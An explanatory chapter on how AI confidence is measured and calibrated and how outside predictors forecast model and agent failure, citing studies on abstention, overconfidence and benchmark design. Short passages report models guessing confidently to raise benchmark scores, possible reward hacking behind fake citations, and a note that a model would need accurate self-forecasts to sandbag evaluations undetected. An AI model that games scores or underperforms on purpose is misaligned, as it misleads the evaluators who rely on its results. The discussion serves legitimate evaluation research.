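Knowing the training data helps a forecaster anticipate whole classes of failure, but a user usually wants to know whether one particular answer is right. Many AI systems can give a confidence estimate with each answer. If these estimates were accurate, nobody would have to build a separate predictor. Their accuracy depends on the method used to obtain them and on how developers trained the system.

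### Where confidence comes from

A network that sorts images into categories computes a raw score z for each category. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with a formula called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The highest probability, which the network computes anyway, serves as the system's confidence. A language model's token probabilities can serve the same purpose when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure, because the model divides its probability among different wordings. If it gives "Paris" 40% and "It is Paris" 35%, neither number alone is its confidence that the answer is Paris.

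Output probabilities can also be systematically too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that advances in network design had made confidence less accurate while reducing errors.

Another way to estimate confidence is to use an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as a warning, like the several recognisers that Salay and colleagues suggest. Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) lists some substitutes that need less computation, such as measuring how much the output changes when random parts of one network are switched off or the input is slightly altered. All these methods fail when every version makes the same mistake, such as calling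 a tiger a cheetah.

For language models, one can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. The best-known measure of this agreement is semantic entropy. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the procedure, one collects K answers and uses a second model to compare them. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, then

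semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose we ask a model ten times what year a bridge opened. Six answers give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1930. The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), the measure is designed to detect confabulations, statements that a model makes up when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

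Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the computation by estimating semantic entropy from the network's internal activations, but its estimates detected false answers less well than methods that use ten times as much computation. Semantic entropy also depends only on how the model's answers vary. A model that gives the same wrong year ten times has a semantic entropy of 0, so a misconception learned from its training data looks like knowledge.

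The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one as a percentage. This takes only a few extra tokens, and it works even when a company hides the model's probabilities. But the model generates the number as it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that the number matches how often the model is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. It gives the other 100 with 60% confidence, and 60 are right.

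The system's calibration is poor, because its stated confidence doesn't match its success rate. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

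The system is right 65% of the time overall. If it stated 65% confidence in every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check because it would lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which form 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 70 × 40 = 2,800 pairs, and the two tie in 70 × 30 + 60 × 40 = 4,500. The AUROC is therefore (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.55.

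The Brier score depends on both properties:

| Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 70% or 60% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 |

The original system has a worse Brier score than one that gives the same confidence estimate every time. Replacing "90%" with "70%" makes it score better than the constant system, but only slightly, because its estimates still don't separate right answers from wrong ones well.

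### Temperature scaling

Developers can often repair calibration after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by one number T before softmax converts them into probabilities. (A language model's temperature setting works by the same division.) A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples they kept out of training. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was the fastest of the methods they compared and often the most effective.

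Suppose the 200 questions in the example were true-or-false. A confidence of 90% means that the two raw scores differ by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and 60% means they differ by 0.41. The T that minimizes the average of −ln p is about 2.44. Dividing the raw scores by T reduces these differences to 0.90 and 0.17, which correspond to confidences of 71% and 54%. The ECE falls from 0.10 to about 0.035. It doesn't reach 0 because a single T cannot lower the first group's confidence by 20 points and leave the second group's unchanged.

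The AUROC remains 0.55 because the answers stay in the same order of confidence. With more than two options, the order of cases can change slightly, but the top option for each case stays the same. Temperature scaling therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. To improve discrimination, a developer has to find a source of confidence that contains more information. Calibration can also get worse on new kinds of data.

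### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set will contain the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the most widely used version. For example, a hospital with a program that classifies skin conditions might want the set to include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

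1. The hospital collects 99 images with known diagnoses that the program did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each image, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the scores and picks a cutoff. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
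4. For a new image, the set includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the program gives a new patient 50% for eczema, 30% for psoriasis and 12% for ringworm, the set is eczema and psoriasis. If it gives 97% for eczema on a clearer image, the set contains only eczema. A larger set indicates that the program is more uncertain.

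The guarantee follows from counting. The 99 calibration images and the new one make 100 cases. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, ignoring ties. The set contains the right diagnosis whenever the new score ranks in the first 90, which has a probability of 90%.

This argument holds however good or bad the program is. If the program guessed at random, the sets would still contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but they would be too large for a doctor to use. The argument does assume exchangeability, meaning that the 100 cases would have been equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if, after collecting the calibration cases, the hospital buys a different camera or starts treating patients from another region.

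The 90% is an average over all patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. The guarantee still holds if the set always contains the right answer for people in the larger group and never for people in the smaller one. If the hospital knows the groups in advance, it can compute a separate cutoff for each, but it needs enough calibration cases from each group. No method can guarantee 90% for every possible patient without further assumptions.

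The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration cases the hospital might have collected. With 99 cases, the true rate for the resulting cutoff has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a hospital may easily get 87% or 93%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually gives a rate between 88% and 92%.

### Declining to answer

When its confidence is too low, a system can also decline to answer and leave the case to a person. This is called selective prediction, and the threshold τ that Zhou and colleagues describe is one example.

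The right threshold depends on how costly a mistake is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above 0 only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 2 points, the threshold is 67%. The system in the example then answers only the questions on which it states 90%. It is right on 70% of those, so it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points per answer. A system that always states 65% would decline every question and earn nothing, although it is perfectly calibrated.

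If a mistake loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. The original system still answers the same questions, but now loses 0.2 points on each on average. With correct calibration, it would state 70% and decline. A system can therefore gain more from being selective if it has good discrimination, but it needs good calibration to stop at the right point. Declining too often also causes problems, because someone else has to handle the cases or leave them undone.

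### Language models before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger language models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

The same paper introduced two measures that later studies often use. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when researchers show it one of its own answers and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers, of the probability that it can answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce this estimate, and this ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions.

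Pre-training tends to produce calibrated probabilities because it minimizes the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If a model's probabilities for a class of answers were all too high, lowering them would reduce this average, so training tends to correct the error. Post-training often has a different objective, such as pleasing human raters. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but much less so after reinforcement learning.

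Part of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. More recently, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared four small open models before and after a stage of post-training that teaches models which answers people prefer. The gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was on average 9 percentage points larger afterward.

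### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation of why language models confidently state falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

Pre-training can lead a model to hallucinate even if the training text contains no errors. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Some facts of this kind never appear in the training text, and the share that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a calibrated pre-trained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid this by always answering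 "I don't know", but then it would no longer imitate its training text well.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score and usually raises it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they tend to choose post-training methods that produce models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini by answering almost everything, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

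When a test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score. It is less certain that this scoring is why hallucinations persist in practice. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both incentives and lack of knowledge as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. A model that invents a birthday may have learned that guessing improves its score, or it may be unable to tell that it doesn't know the date.

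Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question include the scoring rule for wrong answers. If declining to answer earns 75% credit, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is equivalent to scoring a right answer as 1 point, declining as 0, and a mistake as -3.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of this work, tested the proposal by giving 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The tests included a simple remedy for hallucination, in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer would have had a reason to reject it. When the questions stated a 1-point penalty for mistakes, the remedy raised the score from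 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

The models declined more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no remedy, all four scored below 0, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Stated scoring rules work only if a model considers both the rule and its own chance of being right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points and asked ten models to answer or decline. The questions ranged from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The models almost never declined, even at penalties that made declining the better choice for most of the hard questions. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence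 when deciding made almost no difference.

The researchers then had each model state its confidence and used the threshold L / (1 + L) to decide for it whether to answer. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's adjusted score from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it. But on this test all ten models still scored below the 0 they would have earned by declining every question, because their stated confidence was too high for the threshold to work well. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, and its ECE was 0.58.

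Moon separated the effect of the stated threshold from that of the wording. The study tested 12 versions of the four small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on factual questions with short answers. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate, when it should have raised it. The drop was 5.5 percentage points without the added line and less than 1 point with it.

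One model's decisions on up to 40% of questions were inconsistent with any fixed belief; for example, it declined at a low threshold and answered at a higher one. In a further test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers, but they still barely responded to the threshold. A benchmark that reported only how often these models decline would make following one line of the prompt look like caution.

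Larger models respond more to instructions about when to decline, but not reliably. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it declined 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B at thresholds below 80%, and the researchers had to write 20 paraphrases to find wording that worked well for that model.

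Attempts to train models to follow any stated threshold have had limited success. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier failures. One team blamed noise from mixing many thresholds in training, and another argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle them all. Moon trained a small model on a few thresholds and found that it did not consistently follow other thresholds.

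An operator can instead apply the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did. Moon converted P(True) into a probability using labelled questions and let the model answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold then cannot increase the share of questions answered. But the conversion did not transfer well. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, this method scored worse at a threshold of 75% than adding the "I abstain" line. An operator therefore needs labelled examples from the kind of work the system will do.

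### Forecasts before a task begins

An agent may already have done damage by the time it can rate its confidence in a finished answer, so researchers have also asked models to predict, before starting a task, whether they will succeed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve from one version to the next.

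In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the model could decline. The researchers chose tasks so that the model would fail half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each contract, the model learned the result. Over 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned about nothing. Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious about all the tasks but no better at telling which ones it could do.

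Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues because the two studies used different standards. Barkan and colleagues counted decisions as rational if a cutoff estimated from the model's own choices separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. Wang and colleagues compared decisions with the exact cutoff implied by the stated penalty. A model could reliably decline the tasks it is least confident about and still fail to become more careful when the penalty for mistakes rises.

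Poor self-forecasts can limit some kinds of harm. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model must predict which questions it can answer in order to score at a chosen level below its true ability. If it is overconfident, it will score below the chosen level, which evaluators may notice. An agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection each time an action fails, so misjudging which actions will succeed can also expose it.

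Agents are also overconfident on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent typically has to change several files of a real program. Before each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the files but not run or change anything. The last column shows the Brier score for a forecaster who always gave the agent's overall success rate as the estimate.

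| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score for stating the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three models did worse than the forecaster that gives every task the same number. An operator who had tested an agent on a sample of similar tasks would have learned more from the average result than from the agent's own forecasts. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC values are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

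Seeing the finished work did not improve the forecasts. When the second agent reviewed the proposed solution, GPT-5.2-Codex forecast 73% success on average, and the AUROC was slightly lower for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of a technical detail, then 82% after reading a tidy solution that failed.

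Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, at about twice the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by almost the same amount, so it improved calibration but not discrimination. The bug-hunting prompt reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30, while fitting a simple correction to the original estimates, much like temperature scaling, reduced it to 0.01. For the other two models, the prompt lowered estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

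Asking several models offered little protection either, because they were all optimistic in the same way. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

*Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the forecasts exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small one. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

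*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. The researchers asked for the agent's confidence during each attempt and ran the same tasks repeatedly. Early in an attempt, confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for both models. It was much worse at distinguishing which attempts at the same task would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.46 for the larger. Some of the variation between attempts is random, so no early forecast could predict it. But over whole attempts, the number of steps taken separated successes from failures better than the agent's confidence did. For the smaller model, the AUROC was 0.75 for step count and 0.65 for confidence.

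## Predicting success and failure from outside the system

AI systems tend to overestimate their own performance, including those that control a robot or another body. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that the models it tested generally predicted near-complete success before acting and still overestimated their results afterward. An operator can instead train a separate predictor, often called an assessor, on the system's past results. The assessor forecasts whether the system will succeed on a new task before the system runs.

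### How to train an outside predictor

1. Collect results. The operator runs the system on thousands of tasks with known answers and records a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure.
2. Describe each task in numbers, without using the system's answer. One option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Another is to rate how much knowledge or reasoning the task requires.
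3. Fit a formula or a small model that turns the description into a probability of success.
4. Test the predictor on tasks left out of step 3. Leaving out random tasks shows how well it works on familiar kinds of task. Leaving out whole benchmarks shows how well it works on new kinds.

An outside predictor has a record of which of a language model's past answers were right, so it can learn to predict a mistake that the model makes every time, such as calling tigers cheetahs. The model itself normally has no such record.

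The predictor also never reads the system's answer, so a persuasive mistake cannot mislead it. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason to forecast from the task alone. They also describe earlier work in which outside predictors did better than language models' own confidence on more than 100 tasks. But a predictor that reads only the task cannot tell which of two runs on that task will go wrong.

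### Rating what a task demands

The most developed method is ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced in a preprint. *Nature* published the journal version in 2026. ADeLe describes every task on the same 18 scales:

- eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds;
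- five concern knowledge, such as natural science or everyday customs;
- two concern other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person.

A 19th number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. In one of the paper's examples, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she did not see Anne move it. Explaining her behaviour might be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for working with quantities.

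GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, producing almost 290,000 ratings. For each scale, it received the question and a written guide with three sample tasks per level. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 cases and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's ratings scored 0.86 on average against theirs, on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. Raters from outside the team would have made this check stronger, since the authors knew what the scales were meant to measure.

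The researchers next measure a model's abilities. For natural science, for example, they take the questions at each level of that scale and drop any that make a higher demand on another scale. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. If testers repeated the hardest of these science questions 500 times, the model's average score would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

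The 18 abilities form a profile that people can compare with a task's demands. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and the task demands level 4, it will probably fail, however much it knows about the subject. The researchers made the actual forecasts with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one for each of 15 language models, using the 19 numbers as input and the model's successes and failures as the target.

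*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a 2026 follow-up, ties the levels more closely to human performance. It uses a language model to estimate, from people's recorded success rates on test questions, what the rates would be for the world population.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared ADeLe with two predictors that work directly from the text of a question. One was a random forest that used embeddings, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The first number is the AUROC, which measures discrimination, and the second is the ECE, which measures calibration.

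| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.04 |
| Embeddings | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model discriminated as well as ADeLe, though its calibration was worse. On new benchmarks, the embeddings were no better than guessing. For GPT-4o their AUROC was 0.40, so failures tended to get higher forecasts than successes. The predictor had probably learned which topics and wordings were associated with success in the old benchmarks, and these associations did not hold in the new ones. A rating such as "needs level 4 reasoning" has a similar meaning in chemistry and in law, which would explain why ADeLe's performance fell less.

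Part of ADeLe's success comes from features that have little to do with ability. A predictor that used only a question's unusualness, length and guessability had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, a predictor that used six well-chosen numbers had an AUROC of 0.74, almost as good as one that used all 19. Using fewer numbers saves computation, because each rating takes a separate request to a large model. Rating a short question on 18 scales may well take more computation than answering it, but the ratings take little compared with running an agent for hours.

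Publicity for the journal version uses a simpler figure, accuracy. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and a researcher quoted in AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* says "around 90%". These figures should be compared with the accuracy of predicting success every time. That would be 71% for GPT-4o and 84% for OpenAI's o1, because those are the shares of the preprint's questions that the models answered correctly.

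Mixing benchmarks can also make a predictor look better than it is. Suppose half of all questions come from an easy benchmark, on which a model is right 90% of the time, and half from a hard one, on which it is right 30% of the time. A predictor that uses only the benchmark a question came from has an AUROC of 0.81, although it gives every question from the same benchmark the same score. ADeLe's 20 benchmarks varied widely in difficulty, so this effect probably accounts for some of its 0.84 AUROC on familiar tasks.

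### Scoring a model and its predictor together

PredictaBoard, which trains and tests predictors within a single benchmark, supports this suspicion. Pacchiardi and colleagues used the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and paired each model with 12 simple predictors based on representations of the text. In most of the 492 pairs, the predictor did little better than chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7, whereas embeddings averaged 0.81 on ADeLe's mixture. The two studies used different models and embeddings, so the mixture may not account for the whole gap.

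PredictaBoard is designed mainly to rank pairs of a model and a predictor, because ranking predictors alone would favour a model that always fails, while ranking only models would ignore whether anyone can foresee their mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore set a limit on errors, such as 10%, and find the largest share of questions a pair can accept while staying within it, which is a practical measure of the operating range.

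For example, suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and at most 10% of accepted answers may be wrong. If its predictor's forecasts are random, about a quarter of any accepted group will be wrong, so the pair can accept almost nothing. If the forecasts are perfect, the pair can accept all 75 correct answers. A weaker model that answers 60 correctly would do better with a good predictor than the first model would with a random one.

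With a limit of 20%, the best pairs in the experiment could accept a fair share of the questions. The share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every predictor at limits stricter than 5%. The ranking of pairs also changed with the limit, so the best pair for a casual chatbot might be a poor choice for a hospital. When the researchers applied the predictors to BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of reasoning problems, the results were worse and different pairs ranked highest.

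These predictors were deliberately basic, meant as a starting point for others to improve on. They still show that a predictor can help sort easy work from hard work yet be far too inaccurate for uses that allow only one error in a thousand.

### Forecasting agents

An agent's success depends on its scaffold as well as on its language model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory, a method for designing school exams, to coding agents. Their formula is

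P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − β)

Here θₘ is the ability of the language model, θₛ is what the scaffold adds, β is the difficulty of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns θₘ + θₛ − β into a probability. If θₘ = 1, θₛ = 0.5 and β = 2, the agent has a 38% chance of success. A better scaffold with θₛ = 1.5 raises this to 62%.

The researchers estimated β for new tasks from embeddings and from a language model's ratings. On all four coding benchmarks, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming each agent would succeed at its usual rate. The formula can also forecast how a model will do with a scaffold it has never used, provided both appear separately in the data, but it cannot do this for a completely new model.

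This kind of prediction is harder to use before giving an agent real work, because the task descriptions include the reference solution and the tests that check it. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also found that success is predictable, but it too uses features of the correct solution. A programmer with an unsolved bug does not have the information that a benchmark designer has.

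Forecasting whether a task is hard is different from forecasting whether the current attempt is failing. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), mixing the two can make a predictor seem more suitable for stopping bad runs than it is. If an agent fails a task nine times out of ten, a predictor can score well by forecasting failure every time, but an operator who relied on it would also stop the one run that would have succeeded. Difficulty forecasts are more useful before a run, for choosing a model or deciding whether to attempt the task.

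### Predicting tendencies

The predictors so far deal with ability, where more is always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) extended the approach to propensities, where a model can have too much or too little. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, so both fail.

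The researchers represent this with two S-shaped curves multiplied together:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ is the strength of the model's tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, a controls how sharply success falls outside them, and A scales the peak to 1. If u is infinite, too much of the tendency does no harm and the formula reduces to an ordinary ability curve.

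In one experiment, researchers deliberately pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk-taking, willingness to answer questions beyond their knowledge, and a preference for red over blue. Tendencies measured on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and forecasts based on both abilities and tendencies were better than those based on either alone. The method has not yet been shown to measure a harmful tendency that a model acquired by accident in training.

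### People as predictors

Most users have no trained predictor and rely on their own judgement. They tend to assume that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, which is usually true of people.

In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this assumption in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature*. They gave successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families addition problems, anagrams, questions about places, science questions and tasks that involved rearranging information. They then compared the models' results with people's judgements of difficulty.

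Models did better on tasks that people found easy. But the larger and more heavily post-trained models still made some mistakes on these tasks, so users had to check answers at every level of difficulty. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer, for instance by giving an irrelevant reply. Later models much more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers frequently missed errors on hard questions. Schellaert concluded, in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that user supervision is not the solution.

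"Less reliable" in the paper's title means that users had fewer clues about when the later models were wrong, even though those models were right more often overall.

Those models are now old, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. The researchers collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of late 2024, but selected examples can't establish how common a problem is. Among models from 2025, GPT-5-mini often declined to answer the factual questions in SimpleQA, but those that Wang and colleagues tested almost never declined. The old pattern therefore doesn't hold for every new model, but users still can't rely on a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer. It is not yet known whether today's best models are safe to leave unchecked at any level of difficulty.

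People also infer where a system will succeed or fail from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks. The inferences were consistent enough for a program to predict them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

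An invented example shows how this can happen. A weak model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones. Its users notice, so out of 100 questions they give it only the 50 easy ones, and it gets 45 right. A stronger model gets 80 of the 100 right, with its mistakes scattered among easy and hard questions. The hard ones it solves impress its users, who trust it with all 100. If a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 5, the weak model scores 45 − 25 = 20 points and the strong one scores 80 − 100 = −20.

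Pacchiardi and colleagues cite other discouraging studies. People did only slightly better than chance at forecasting which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly. A model's explanation of its answer did not help people judge whether the answer was right, and according to Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the answer was correct. An ability profile might help by replacing a vague impression of intelligence with something more specific, but this needs testing with users.

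### Blind spots in the record

A predictor fitted to past tasks can learn only from the failures those tasks revealed. For example, a predictor trained on ordinary questions would have had no basis for predicting the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found when they asked for answers formatted as code.

ADeLe's results on new benchmarks are a partial answer. The predictor had no results from those benchmarks, yet its AUROC of 0.75 was well above chance, so some of what it learned carries over. But all the benchmarks, new and old, consisted of written questions with clear answers, and the researchers had removed questions that seemed ambiguous or that two AI graders could not agree on. People's real requests are often ambiguous and are not filtered this way.

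Predictions also worsened more on new benchmarks for reasoning models. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1 and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the range of tasks and a shortage of questions that the strongest models fail. They expect a broader collection of questions to reverse much of the drop, which is plausible but untested. The collection would have to keep growing, because better models fail fewer of the existing questions, leaving fewer failures to learn from.

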